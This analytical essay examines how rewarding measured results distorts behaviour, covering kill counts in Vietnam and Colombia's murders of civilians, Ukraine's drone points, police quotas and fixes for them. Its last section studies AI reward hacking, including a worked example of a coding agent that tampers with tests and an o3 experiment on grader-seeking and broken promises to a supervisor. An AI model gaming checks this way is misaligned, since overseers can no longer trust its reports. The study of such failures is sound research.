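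The Guardian reports that Russian casualties in September 2025 were twice as high as in October 2024, partly because the reward rose from 6 points to 12. If Laichter's date is right, the 12-point reward took effect during September and could have contributed. But the earlier rise to 6 points also came between the two months, so comparing them doesn't show how much the later rise added. The Guardian also reports that the number of participating units grew from 95 to 400, which would raise the number of claims even if each unit fought as before. Shevko had already counted more than 420 units in June, so it isn't clear when they joined.

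Much else changed as well. Ukraine had more drones, Russia was sending more small groups on foot, and Russian losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there are fewer leaves to hide under. An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes Russia's weaker attacks in 2026 partly to drones, but more to Ukraine's success in using drones, infantry and artillery together. Withheld intelligence is therefore more worrying, because these forces can only work together if they share what they know.

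No independent study has yet separated the effect of the points from these other causes. Nearly all drone units now take part, so few are left for comparison. A researcher with access to DELTA could instead study what happened when point values changed. For example, if hits on drone operators rose sharply in April 2026 while hits on infantry in the same places did not, the new point value would be a likely explanation. The researcher would also need to check that crews had not begun to label more of the dead as drone operators.

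Until someone does this, most of the evidence for the programme comes from the people who run it. Fedorov became defence minister and was its most prominent advocate until Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026, reportedly after he clashed with generals over procurement. Pope (2026), in *Will Ukraine's drone lords seize power?*, describes protests in his defence by young Ukrainians who hoped that robots might die in their place. The programme continued after his dismissal, and the ministry was still adjusting its point values in December.

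### Fifty thousand losses a month

In January 2026 Zelensky set a goal for the whole war effort of about 50,000 Russian losses a month. He called this the "optimal level" because Russia would then lose more soldiers than it could send as reinforcements. This is the same idea as the crossover point that American planners hoped to reach in Vietnam.

By May, Fedorov was saying that for five months in a row Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilise. Drones had killed or incapacitated about 35,200 Russians in April. That is well below Zelensky's figure, but it excludes losses caused by other weapons. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told the *Washington Post* that Ukraine's figures do not separate the wounded from the dead. It is also unclear how many of the wounded later return to fight. A soldier who goes back to the front after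 three months still counts as a loss in the month he was hit, even though his return reduces the number of men Russia has to replace.

Ukraine's videos make its count of enemy losses more reliable than MACV's, but they don't show how many soldiers Russia can recruit. Russia can raise that number by paying recruits more or drafting more men.

Franz-Stefan Gady, a military analyst in Vienna, thinks it is reasonable to assume that Russia has been losing more men than it recruits. But he warns that the country "is not going to run out of manpower," and he did not see its forces growing or shrinking much. If he is right, losses and recruitment were nearly equal in the spring, and a small change in either could have put Russia on the other side of the crossover point.

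Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation, said that at that rate of losses Russia could not build up reserves and might struggle to keep up its attacks through the year. But he does not think killing infantry will be enough to win the war. He thinks the most important thing is for Ukraine to expand its strikes deeper behind the front, the kind of mission that Rostyslav's unit had flown without earning points.

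Ukraine can also measure success by the movement of the front line, which does not depend on the points. In the spring of 2026 the Black Bird Group judged that Russia's offensive had clearly lost momentum since late 2025 and that Ukrainian advances outweighed Russian gains. If the kill count kept rising while Ukraine lost ground, its commanders would see the mismatch on a map.

### Strike videos as training data

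After analysts award the points, the videos also help to train software that recognises military targets. The team behind DELTA runs a training platform called Avengers Labs, which has about five million annotated battlefield images, most of them from DELTA. The images show tanks, artillery, infantry, air defences and Russian drones, according to Averre.

Labels on an annotated image identify objects and their locations. During training, the software predicts the labels, a program compares its predictions with the correct labels, and the training procedure adjusts the software to make similar mistakes less likely. The software learns from these labels, not from e-points or any other reward for successful strikes. Ukraine's existing detection system, also called Avengers, analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month.

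The points could still influence what the software learns, because they give crews a reason to film some things more than others. If an archive consisted only of claimed strikes, it would contain many valuable targets and few of the people and vehicles that crews had rightly left alone. Software trained on images of thousands of military trucks but hardly any farm trucks may mistake a farm truck for a military one. DELTA also collects ordinary surveillance video, so its developers can correct this imbalance if they include enough civilian scenes and label them carefully.

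A wrong label can also cause errors in many later strikes. If an analyst accepts a civilian van as a military vehicle, the unit gets undeserved points once, but training the software on that image may lead it to repeat the mistake. One bad label among millions will make little difference, but the effect could be large if analysts regularly make the same mistake, such as treating every man near a trench as a soldier.

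Ukraine's allies want to use the archive too. Britain gained access to Avengers Labs in August 2026, and 12 of the 92 British defence companies that applied received permission to use it. Denmark's military signed a similar agreement in November. The allies' engineers will train software partly on scenes that Ukrainian crews filmed to earn points, whose values the ministry set for its own war.

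## Which distortions recurred, and why?

In most of these cases, people improved their numbers without doing more of what their superiors wanted, but the evidence is much stronger for some cases than for others. In the table, "documented" means records, research, an official inquiry or a confession supports the entry. "Alleged" means the claim rests on unconfirmed testimony or a disputed reading of the evidence. "Not found" means the works cited on that case do not describe the problem, though it may still have occurred.

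| Distortion | Vietnam | Colombia | New York | Rio | Phoenix | German pilots | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated counts | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Innocents relabelled as enemies | Documented | Documented | Documented | Alleged | Alleged | Not found | Not found |
| Easy targets preferred | Alleged | Documented | Documented | Not found | Alleged | Not found | Alleged |
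| Unmeasured work neglected | Documented | Alleged | Not found | Alleged | Not found | Not found | Alleged |
| Risk shifted to others | Documented | Documented | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Alleged |
| Rivalry over credit | Documented | Documented | Not found | Not found | Not found | Documented | Alleged |
| Pressure on those who verify | Documented | Documented | Documented | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
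| Promotion of those who game the count | Alleged | Alleged | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| An opponent who adapts to the metric | Alleged | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

For the police, the first row includes crime figures that officers falsely lowered, and the second includes people they stopped without good grounds.

False numbers are the distortion with the most documented cases. In all four, the people who wanted a good figure, or their close colleagues, also recorded it. The economist Canice Prendergast warns against performance pay "where a person both diagnoses and cures the problem". Acemoglu and colleagues quote this warning because the Colombian army went against it. German pilots needed a witness and Ukrainian crews need two videos, which may be why neither case has evidence of inflated totals. Phoenix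 offices kept their own records, but nobody has an independent list of Viet Cong to check them against.

Army statistics in Human Rights Watch's *On Their Watch* (2015) suggest how relabelling and a preference for easy targets can occur together. Colombian soldiers reported killing 27 common criminals in combat in 2004 and 325 in 2007, more than the 239 ELN guerrillas they reported killing that year. The police were responsible for pursuing common criminals, and soldiers could lawfully kill criminals only in very limited circumstances. Reported killings of common criminals fell to 7 in 2009, after the government acted against the murders.

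A retired lieutenant colonel who admitted to at least 27 of the murders told prosecutors that General Montoya named the army's ten best units every Monday. By his account, a battalion with four kills and one guerrilla who had laid down his arms ranked above a battalion with one kill and 40 such guerrillas, even though the second had taken 36 more fighters out of the war.

People who chased the count often left others to face the consequences. One American general quoted by History News Network shuddered to think how many soldiers had died "on a body-counting mission". By 2015 Colombian courts had convicted about 800 soldiers and officers, mostly of low rank, but prosecutors had charged none of the 16 generals they were investigating.

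People who checked the numbers or testified about them also came under pressure. In August 1967 MACV's new intelligence chief told his officers that headquarters would not accept an estimate of enemy strength above the one the press already had. Moïse notes that one analyst later titled his account of this period "Being Ordered to Lie". In Colombia, Sergeant Carlos Mora, whose testimony helped convict a lieutenant colonel, said that army officials had tried to commit him to a psychiatric clinic, as New York police officials had done to Adrian Schoolcraft. Another Colombian soldier, Nixón de Jesús Cárcamo, told prosecutors in 2014 that he feared for his life because he was giving evidence about his superiors. He was murdered in a military detention centre 11 days later.

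Little evidence shows that opponents adapted to a metric. The North Vietnamese limited their losses by choosing when to fight, and Russia pulled its vehicles back from the front, but both would have had good military reasons to do so even if nobody had been counting. Such tactics can make a measure useless even when the enemy doesn't know it exists.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that pressure on a proxy can break its link to the goal. Several can operate at once, so each case below illustrates one variant but may also involve others.

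Regressional Goodhart occurs because a high score on an imperfect measure usually reflects luck as well as merit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. In Ukraine, drone units with high scores get more drones, but a score depends on both the unit's skill and how busy its sector is. Suppose skill and luck each follow a bell curve and vary equally between units. If a unit scores 20 points above average, ten of those points will, on average, come from skill and ten from luck. The unit may deserve more drones than an average unit, but not as many more as its score alone would justify.

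The problem is worse if very large errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. If the error follows a bell curve, a higher score still tends to mean a better result. But if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extremely good results, the highest scores go with worse results.

Something similar may have happened in Colombia, where the number of guerrillas in an area limited how many a unit could kill, but a unit could keep raising its count by murdering civilians. The Pedro Nel Ospina Battalion, which specialised in public works such as bridges, reported 86 combat kills in 2006, the most in the country according to a former battalion official. A former intelligence officer of the battalion calculated that 72 of the people it reported killed in 2006 and 2007 had not died in combat. Ranking battalions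 by reported kills could therefore have put one of the worst at the top.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure to raise a measure pushes it into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. ICE's arrests are an example if the goal of immigration enforcement is to remove people with criminal convictions, because convictions were much rarer among the additional people ICE arrested than among those it had arrested before. The arrest target was not the only possible reason for the difference, but an official who assumed the old relationship still held would have badly overestimated what the extra arrests achieved.

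Causal Goodhart occurs when the principal's action changes how the measure relates to the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. American bombing in Vietnam had a comparable effect. Killing a guerrilla normally weakens the enemy, but in the villages that Dell and Querubin studied, the air strikes that added to the body count also made new guerrilla squads more likely. An additional death therefore no longer indicated the same loss of enemy strength.

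In adversarial Goodhart, someone whose goals differ from the principal's breaks the link between the metric and what the principal wants. This can be an enemy or someone the principal pays. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Colombian soldiers similarly murdered farm workers to earn leave.

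Those soldiers also changed whom they killed to avoid being caught. In December 2007 residents complained at a meeting in Ocaña, in the north-east, that relatives and neighbours had disappeared. According to Justice Info, the army units there then began to bring in young men from other cities, and deliberately chose many who had mental illnesses or used drugs. The murders came to light when some of the victims were found to be from Soacha, 635 kilometres away.

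### Incentives and selection

A quota can do harm in two ways. It gives officers already in command a reason to act differently, which is the incentive effect. If the institution also promotes officers who meet the quota and removes those who miss it, it changes who is in command, which is the selection effect. Selection can make an army worse even if no officer changes his behaviour.

Suppose an army has 100 battalion commanders, ten of whom are willing to fake kills and so always meet the quota. Each year half of the honest commanders miss it and lose their posts, and one in ten of their replacements is willing to fake. After one year there are about 14 or 15 fakers, and after three years about 23. In Acemoglu and colleagues' data, Colombian brigade commanders stayed in their posts for an average of only 1.56 years, so the army had many chances to select commanders in this way.

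Several accounts suggest that officers' careers in Colombia's army depended on meeting kill quotas. Colonel Borja said that officers who missed the quota lost their posts or had to move. A lieutenant from another brigade recalled that in February 2008 a new battalion commander demanded one kill a month from each company commander and threatened to punish those who fell short. Guatemala's army may have had similar incentives during the civil war. The Catholic archdiocese's human rights office concluded that competition for advancement had made contempt for life the most important quality for promotion.

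It is harder to show that faked kills won promotions. Human Rights Watch names four Colombian generals who had earlier commanded brigades. Prosecutors were investigating troops from each brigade for at least 28 murders committed during the general's command, and in one case at least 113. Three of the generals went on to lead the army, and the fourth led the armed forces. But nearly every brigade had such cases, so almost anyone who rose through brigade command in those years would have had some on his record. In 2016, eight years after the rewards ended, Colombia promoted to general at least five officers accused of executing civilians (Levesque 2016, *Colombia promoting military chiefs accused of war crimes*).

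An incentive can disappear as soon as the reward does, but the people a quota helped to promote may stay for decades. The murders dropped sharply within a year of the scandal. By then the government had dismissed only 27 officers, far too few to replace the commanders of the more than 180 units that prosecutors have linked to the murders. Most of the remaining officers must have stopped because their rewards or their risk of punishment had changed, so selection was probably not the main cause of the murders.

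It may still have made them harder to investigate. According to a leaked American embassy cable, the army's inspector general said in 2009 that the army's commander, General González Peña, was trying to block his inquiries. González Peña is one of the four generals Human Rights Watch names.

### Could other causes explain the same harm?

The cases in the table cannot show how often rewards for kills go wrong, because failed schemes attract inquiries and those that cause no scandal are unlikely to lead to a tribunal. According to Guernica's *Anything That Moves*, enemy dead had already become the main indicator of success in Korea by 1951, but Kinnard surveyed only generals who had served in Vietnam, a war that the United States lost.

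Colombia has many documented entries partly because prosecutors and judges have worked on its case for so long. Ukraine's war is still going on, and nobody has examined its points system in comparable depth. Al-Majdalani describes the pursuit of points there as a risk and does not claim to have observed it. The lack of evidence that civilians were murdered or relabelled in Ukraine is encouraging, but a full inquiry that found no such cases would be much stronger evidence.

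Most of the cases also lack a comparison with similar people who were not under the same pressure. The studies of German pilots and of Rio's later bonus for reducing crime come closest to providing one. The comparisons in the Colombian study account for only a small part of the murders. Brigade XI, where Borja had served, offers another rough comparison. Its reported killings fell from 181 a year to 60 after General Jorge Salgado took over. Salgado also investigated the killings and fired Borja, so closer checks may have mattered as much as a different attitude to the count.

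Weak courts and brutal strategies could have caused much of the same violence even without kill-count rewards. Soldiers in Colombia had killed civilians and staged them as combat deaths since the 1980s, long before Uribe's rewards, and some military judges told them how to make the scene look like combat. Peru's truth commission documented cold-blooded killings by the army, navy and police between 1983 and 1996, and blamed them partly on a strategy that prioritised killing insurgents and their sympathisers over capturing them.

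These other causes are less able to explain behaviour that follows the details of a scoring rule. New York commanders valued stolen goods below the threshold for a serious theft, and police in Rio appear to have reclassified robberies when a bonus deadline approached. A Colombian soldier said that his unit murdered his brother in April 2007 because the men wanted days off for Mother's Day. Brutality or weak courts might explain why soldiers would kill a civilian, but not why they would time the killing to get leave for a holiday.

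By this test, falsified counts are the best-supported distortion, with evidence from two wars and two police forces. It is also well established that Colombian soldiers murdered innocent people and relabelled them as enemy dead to raise the count. In Vietnam, the rule that counted every dead man of fighting age made relabelling easy, but nobody knows how many civilians died because of the count. The preference for easy targets is fairly well supported, since Colombian soldiers chose marginalised people whose deaths few would investigate, and New York officers avoided difficult stops once they had nearly met their quotas. The evidence on rivalry comes from the best comparison, but the pilots competed over real victories and mostly endangered themselves.

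The evidence that rewards caused the other distortions is weaker. An army may neglect villages or put civilians at risk because of its doctrine, and officials often obstruct inquiries that could embarrass them, even when kills aren't counted. It is plausible that officers who gamed the count were promoted, but nobody has compared the careers of those who faked kills with those of officers who refused.

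## Which countermeasures helped?

Colombian soldiers murdered more civilians in 2007 than in any other year of the scandal, and by 2009 the murders had nearly stopped. No countermeasure in the other cases preceded such a large improvement. But Colombia's government changed the rewards, the investigations and some of the commanders within about three years, so the evidence that these reforms worked as a group is much better than the evidence that any one of them did.

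### The Colombian reforms

The government began in June 2006, when the defence ministry agreed with the attorney general's office that civilian investigators would make the first inspection whenever soldiers reported a death in combat. The investigators told Alston that they reached 95 percent of the scenes, according to his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010). The military said that getting them there could cost as much as $8,000 a case. At $8,000 each, reaching the scenes of all 1,806 deaths that the security forces reported in 2008 would have cost about $14 million.

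The murders peaked in the year after this agreement, so it was not enough by itself. Soldiers could still rearrange a scene before the investigators arrived. The investigators were also slow, and by July 2009 they had held 1,800 cases for more than six months without passing them to prosecutors.

In November 2007 the military command began ranking demobilisations, in which fighters give themselves up, above captures, and captures above deaths in combat. This made kills less valuable. It also made false claims harder, because a prisoner or defector is alive and can tell a judge who he is. The deaths of armed groups' leaders still carried extra weight, but soldiers would also struggle to pass off a farm worker as a well-known guerrilla leader.

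In 2008, captures and demobilisations began to count towards two military medals, and a new directive made clear that officials could not receive the rewards meant for informants. But Alston worried more about commanders' discretionary funds, which these rules did not cover. One commander told him he had $2,000 a month to spend. Leave for kills was also informal and varied between units. Another commander said he never gave it, because it might distort his soldiers' judgement.

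The Soacha scandal broke in September 2008. According to Colombia Reports, the defence ministry set up a special commission on 29 September without consulting General Montoya, who still commanded the army. A month later the government dismissed three generals, 17 other officers and seven non-commissioned officers, and Montoya resigned soon afterwards. The army also placed legal advisers in its units and inspectors in its divisions. The number of prosecutors working on such killings rose that year from 8 to 20.

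### How fast the murders fell

In 2009, prosecutors gave Alston figures of 397 alleged unlawful killings by state agents in 2007 and 112 in 2008, a fall of 72 percent. By 2015, when Human Rights Watch published its report, prosecutors were investigating more than 1,100 from 2007 and more than 550 from 2008, so the fall was closer to half. Frightened families often wait years to report a murder, so the most recent year in such figures tends to look better than it was.

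Even the smaller fall probably began before the scandal. If all 550 killings in 2008 took place before the dismissals at the end of October, that would be 55 a month, down from about 92 a month in 2007. The new ranking of results may have contributed to the fall, but Human Rights Watch found it unclear how much the 2007 directives had changed commanders' practices.

After the scandal the murders almost ended. By June 2009 prosecutors had received only six complaints about killings committed since Soacha, and non-governmental organisations had recorded fewer than ten. Alston warned that it was too early to be sure, but figures Acemoglu and colleagues later compiled for 2009 and 2010 confirmed the drop. In March 2010 Juan Manuel Santos, who won the presidency later that year, overstated the drop by saying there had not been "a single false positive case since October 2008" (Pugsley, 2010, *UN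 blames government rewards for ‘false positives’*). Human Rights Watch mentions reports of some later cases. Sur's column *The New York Times y la patria boba* recalls that the New York Times warned of the practice's return under the army command that took over in December 2018.

Only 16 of the 1,056 cases assigned to the prosecutors' human rights unit by April 2009 had ended in convictions, so soldiers cannot have stopped because they saw their comrades going to prison. They may have expected more convictions, or responded to the dismissals, the press coverage or the smaller rewards for kills. All of these affected the whole army at about the same time, so the national totals cannot separate their effects.

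Figures for individual brigades offer a partial clue. The table gives the killings that prosecutors were investigating when Human Rights Watch wrote its report.

| Brigade | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| XI | 125 | 13 |
| IV | 91 | 14 |
| XVI | 63 | 1 |
| IX | 41 | 45 |
| X | 37 | 8 |
| VIII | 21 | 19 |

All six brigades were subject to the same directives, but alleged murders in Brigades VIII and IX barely changed before the scandal year ended. The effect of the national order to value captures above kills evidently varied between brigades, possibly because local commanders differed in how much they cared about it. Prosecutors may also have investigated some brigades more thoroughly than others, although that would affect the counts for both years.

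The reforms do not seem to have helped the guerrillas much. The security forces reported killing 3,133 guerrillas and criminals in 2007 and 317 in the first five months of 2009, about three-quarters fewer per month. Yet Acemoglu and colleagues' data show fewer guerrilla attacks in 2009 and 2010 than during the years of strong rewards. However, Alston noted that killings by guerrillas declined in 2008 but rose again in 2009.

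### An audit inside one brigade

Brigade XI had the largest fall in the table. Its commander, General Salgado, had examined his units' reports of combat deaths and fired Colonel Borja, whose unit's reports contained irregularities.

Acemoglu and colleagues date Salgado's arrival to November 2017, but this must be a misprint for 2007. The newspaper article they cite for the story appeared in April 2016, and Human Rights Watch lists Salgado as the brigade's commander in 2007 and 2008.

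After he arrived, the brigade's reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60. If the prosecutors' figures cover roughly the same years, removing the alleged murders leaves 56 kills a year before he arrived (181 minus 125) and 47 after (60 minus 13). Reported kills fell by two-thirds, while kills that prosecutors had not questioned fell by only about a sixth. On this estimate, most of the drop came from fewer false claims, and the brigade did only slightly less real fighting.

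An audit like Salgado's is cheap, because much of the evidence is already in the army's files. Human Rights Watch lists several warning signs that commanders could have noticed in the reports they received:

- Some of the dead had only handguns, including ones that did not work.
- Lightly armed criminals had supposedly attacked heavily armed soldiers.
- Some units reported many kills although they rarely fought or worked where there were no guerrillas.

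But the audit depended on a commander who wanted to know the truth. Salgado was already a general, so he had less to gain from a high count than a colonel hoping for promotion. The new national ranking of results also coincided with his arrival and may explain part of the fall. An officer who had commanded troops in the brigade told prosecutors that murders were still a way of operating there in 2008. He also said that a new brigade commander had asked him for three combat kills a month, but Human Rights Watch doesn't name the commander or date the request.

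### Inspecting crime records

An outside inspectorate has regularly inspected police crime records in England and Wales since 2014. It began because it was concerned that performance targets were affecting how forces recorded crime. Inspectors check whether the crimes people reported appear in a force's records, then estimate the share that forces recorded. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?* gives that share for the first and latest inspections.

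| Type of crime | Recorded in 2014 | Recorded in 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | 80.5% | 94.8% |
| Violent crime | 66.9% | 93.6% |
| Sexual offences | 74.2% | 95.9% |

The number of crimes missing from the records fell from more than 800,000 a year to about 285,000. Sampling error cannot explain the improvement. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* gives a margin of 2 percentage points either way for the 2014 estimate, and 0.3 points for the 2021–22 estimate that 92.4 percent of crimes were recorded.

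It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the inspections. The inspectorate made 13 recommendations in 2014, all of which were carried out, and later graded each force publicly. In the 2021–25 round, it initially graded four forces inadequate, and all four had improved when inspectors returned. But the rules for recording crime also changed, which HMICFRS says contributed to the improvement, and the government had already abolished its national targets. Every force was subject to inspection, so there are no uninspected forces to compare them with.

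The inspections also left some large gaps. In the 2021–25 round, forces recorded between 86.4 and 98.1 percent of crimes. When officers closed a report as antisocial behaviour directed at a particular person, they recorded only 51.9 percent of the crimes involved, and half of those they missed were harassment. A force under pressure to look good could still keep some crimes out of its figures by classifying them as something else.

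An inspection grade can itself become a target. If inspectors penalise only missing crimes, an officer can protect his force by recording every doubtful report. HMICFRS found that 2.3 percent of recorded crimes should not have been recorded, which it attributes partly to officers not knowing the rules well enough. Officers had entered some of these crimes "just in case". Because inspectors look for both kinds of error, a force gains less by replacing one with the other.

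### Banning quotas

Banning police quotas costs almost nothing, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Edwards and Rushin found that coercive policing did not decline after states restricted quotas, though its quality may have improved.

This result makes sense if supervisors keep counting arrests. A quota ban removes the extra reward for the arrest that reaches the required number, but supervisors can still give better shifts to whoever made the most arrests, which rewards each one. They can also call the quota a "performance goal", as in New York, or set it only by word of mouth, as an ICE officer testified.

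A ban would probably work better if it also covered informal targets and gave officers a safe way to report them. Neither Schoolcraft nor Polanco could have proved much without secret recordings. None of the studies in these cases tested such a ban.

### Paying teachers by photograph

The countermeasures so far either weakened a reward or checked for abuse after the fact. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) tested whether a strong reward could work if the measure was hard to fake from the start. The experiment took place in single-teacher village schools in Rajasthan, India, run by the charity Seva Mandir. A school closed whenever its teacher was absent, which happened 44 percent of the time before the experiment.

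The charity gave cameras to teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped the date and time on every picture. Heavy tape and a seal protected the buttons that set the clock. A day counted only if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

Teachers in these schools earned 1,000 rupees for 20 credited days in a month, plus or minus 50 rupees for each day above or below 20, with a minimum of 500. A teacher credited with 24 days received 1,200 rupees, and one credited with 15 received 750. Teachers in 56 comparison schools received 1,000 rupees however often they came. The charity reminded them that they could lose their jobs for repeated absence, but it dismissed nobody during the study.

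Researchers visited every school unannounced once a month for 30 months and found teachers absent 21 percent of the time in the camera schools and 42 percent in the others. The visits did not affect anyone's pay, so teachers had no reason to fake attendance for them. They would also have exposed teachers who gathered eight children for the morning photograph, went home and returned for the afternoon one.

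When their schools were open, teachers in the camera schools were as likely to be teaching as those in the other schools, so they did not offset their better attendance by working less in class. After a year, their pupils scored a modest 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. After two and a half years, pupils in the camera schools were 10 percentage points more likely to have moved on to a regular primary school, which required passing a test.

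Cameras might have improved attendance by making teachers feel watched. Duflo and colleagues used the 500-rupee minimum to separate this effect from that of the money. A teacher who has attended four days and has only five left in the month cannot get past ten, so attending another day earns nothing extra. On the first day of the next month, attendance can raise the teacher's pay again, although the camera is the same. The researchers modelled how attendance changed with the value of another day and found that the money alone could explain the difference between the two groups of schools. When they set the reward in the model to zero, it closely predicted attendance in the comparison schools, whose data they had not used to build it.

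In the Colombian model, α was the chance of passing off a murder as a real result. The camera had an effect similar to lowering α almost to zero, which made it safe to raise the incentive strength b.

The experiment had two advantages that armies rarely have. First, attendance was close to what the charity wanted, since pupils cannot learn at a village school when it is shut, whereas a verified kill may do nothing for security. Second, the charity had more power than the teachers it monitored. J-PAL, a research centre that helped collect the data, notes that teachers in government schools often have more political power and might resist daily monitoring. Senior army officers could presumably resist it even more.

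### Giving up the count

American generals who had served in Vietnam tried not to repeat the body count. Schwarzkopf, who had once invented figures to satisfy his callers, refused to publish one when he led the 1991 war against Iraq. He called such counts "a wild guess that tends to mislead people", according to Scripps News' *Body Counts Didn't Mean Success In Vietnam, Won't With ISIS*. Tommy Franks, who led the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told reporters, "We don't do body counts."

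But documents that WikiLeaks released in 2010 showed that the military still kept a private record of deaths. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a 2009 report that US forces in Afghanistan had resumed using enemy deaths as a measure of success.

In January 2015 the US ambassador to Iraq, Stuart Jones, said that air strikes had killed more than 6,000 fighters of the jihadist group Islamic State (ISIS). Chuck Hagel, the defence secretary and a Vietnam veteran, would not confirm the number. He said he had been in a war with daily body counts, "and we lost that war." Hagel preferred to judge progress by the damage to the group's recruitment, supply lines and leadership. Such damage is closer to the goal than a number of dead, but it is harder to measure, and the same officers may still report it.

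Public counts returned more openly in autumn 2025, when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, regularly announced how many people had died in US strikes on boats that the administration said were smuggling drugs.

An army could publish its kill counts without using them to decide promotions. It could also keep the counts secret and promote the officers with the highest ones, which would make implausible numbers harder for outsiders to notice. The American policy was mainly about publication, and no study has measured whether it changed how commanders judged their subordinates, so we do not know whether it prevented any false reports or deaths.

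Another option is to keep the count and add a better measure beside it. MACV did this with the Hamlet Evaluation System but kept rewarding officers for high body counts.

### How strong is the evidence?

The table ranks the countermeasures by how well the evidence shows that they worked, from strongest to weakest.

| Countermeasure | Basis for the ranking |
|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant attendance records in India | A randomised experiment with independent visits |
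| Rio's bonus for fewer deaths | A comparison of areas that could still earn it with areas that could not |
| The Colombian reforms as a whole | A very large and sudden fall across the country |
| Inspection of crime records in England and Wales | Repeated estimates, but no uninspected forces |
| The audit of Brigade XI | One brigade before and after a new commander |
| Bans on police quotas | Eleven agencies, with small and tentative effects |
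| Ukraine's video checks and changing point values | Mostly accounts by officials and soldiers |
| Not publishing body counts | No measured effect |

Some of these positions are debatable. The inspectors in England and Wales measured their results far more carefully than anyone measured the Colombian murders, and their evidence isn't weak. But recording improved gradually over a decade in which much else changed, which makes other causes harder to rule out. In Colombia, the practice had spread to almost every brigade and then ended suddenly, and few other explanations could account for that.

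The two studies at the top cover the settings least like a war. Teachers in Rajasthan had no enemy trying to deceive the camera, and Rio's police earned their bonus for preventing deaths. Colombia is the closest precedent for an army that pays for kills. A government that wanted the same result would have to adopt most of the reforms together, since nobody knows which it could safely leave out.

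## Do AI agents rewarded for outcomes behave in the same way?

The Colombian soldiers who killed civilians to get leave for a holiday knew about the leave and wanted it. An AI agent's reward, however, is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the agent. AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we should not assume such an agent wants its reward.

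Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. Suppose designers reward an agent whenever it eats pizza. Each reward strengthens whatever led to the pizza, such as recognising a pizzeria and going in. On Turner's account, this produces an agent that goes and eats pizza, but not necessarily one that would skip the pizza if offered the reward directly. Turner's essay covers only training methods that work this way, but developers use such methods for language models too.

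If Turner is right, an AI agent may not respond to an incentive the way an officer responds to news of a bonus. But quotas can also do harm through selection, by removing officers who miss them, and this effect does not depend on anyone's motives.

### Selection without desire

Where an army replaces a commander, training strengthens some of an agent's behaviours at the expense of others. Suppose a coding agent tampers with the tests in 5 percent of its attempts and works honestly in the rest. Tampered attempts pass 90 percent of the time and honest ones 30 percent. If each round of training makes the agent behave as it did in the attempts that passed, it will soon tamper in most of its attempts.

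| Rounds of training | Share of attempts that involve tampering |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 | 81% |

Real training changes an agent in the same direction, but in much smaller steps. The speed depends on how much more often tampering succeeds than honest work. On hard tasks, where honest work passes only 3 percent of the time, tampering would rise from 5 to 61 percent of attempts in a single round. Tampering would disappear if the grader gave every tampered attempt a zero. If the agent never tried tampering, training could not reinforce it.

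Rogero (2026) gives a harmless example in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explained that it had built a program to score replies for a "nerdy" personality, and that the program gave higher scores to replies that mentioned these creatures. Models trained on these scores mentioned goblins more often, and OpenAI then used their replies to train new models. We can explain this without supposing that ChatGPT wanted a high score.

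Proxies can also fail under other kinds of training. Rogero describes software trained to recognise pneumonia from labelled X-rays, without being rewarded for outcomes. It learned to recognise hospitals where pneumonia was common and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Still, on one benchmark that Rogero cites, models that had gone through reinforcement learning did more reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small artificial worlds and found that reinforcement learning did not correct their reward hacking. These worlds may be a poor guide to larger tasks.

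### Do language models seek the reward anyway?

Turner's argument may fit language models less well than simpler agents. Before reward training begins, a language model has learned from a large amount of text, including descriptions of tests, graders and rewards. If it sometimes reasons about what the grader will reward, and this raises its score, training can strengthen that reasoning.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested this on OpenAI's o3 model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They took versions of o3 from different points in its reward training, before any safety training. They made two copies of each and trained the copies on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers.

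One copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while users or developers prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. The researchers defined the grader gap as the first copy's rate of list comprehensions minus the second copy's. If the first copy used them 70 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

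The gap was positive, in the grader's favour, and tended to grow from the early versions of o3 to the late ones. Using two copies rules out some simpler explanations. If the documents had only reminded the model that list comprehensions exist, both copies would have used them more and the gap would have stayed near zero. If the model had served the user, the gap would have been negative. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small.

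The same method worked for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. What the model had learned about the grader strongly affected whether the late version kept its promise, but had little effect on the early version's behaviour.

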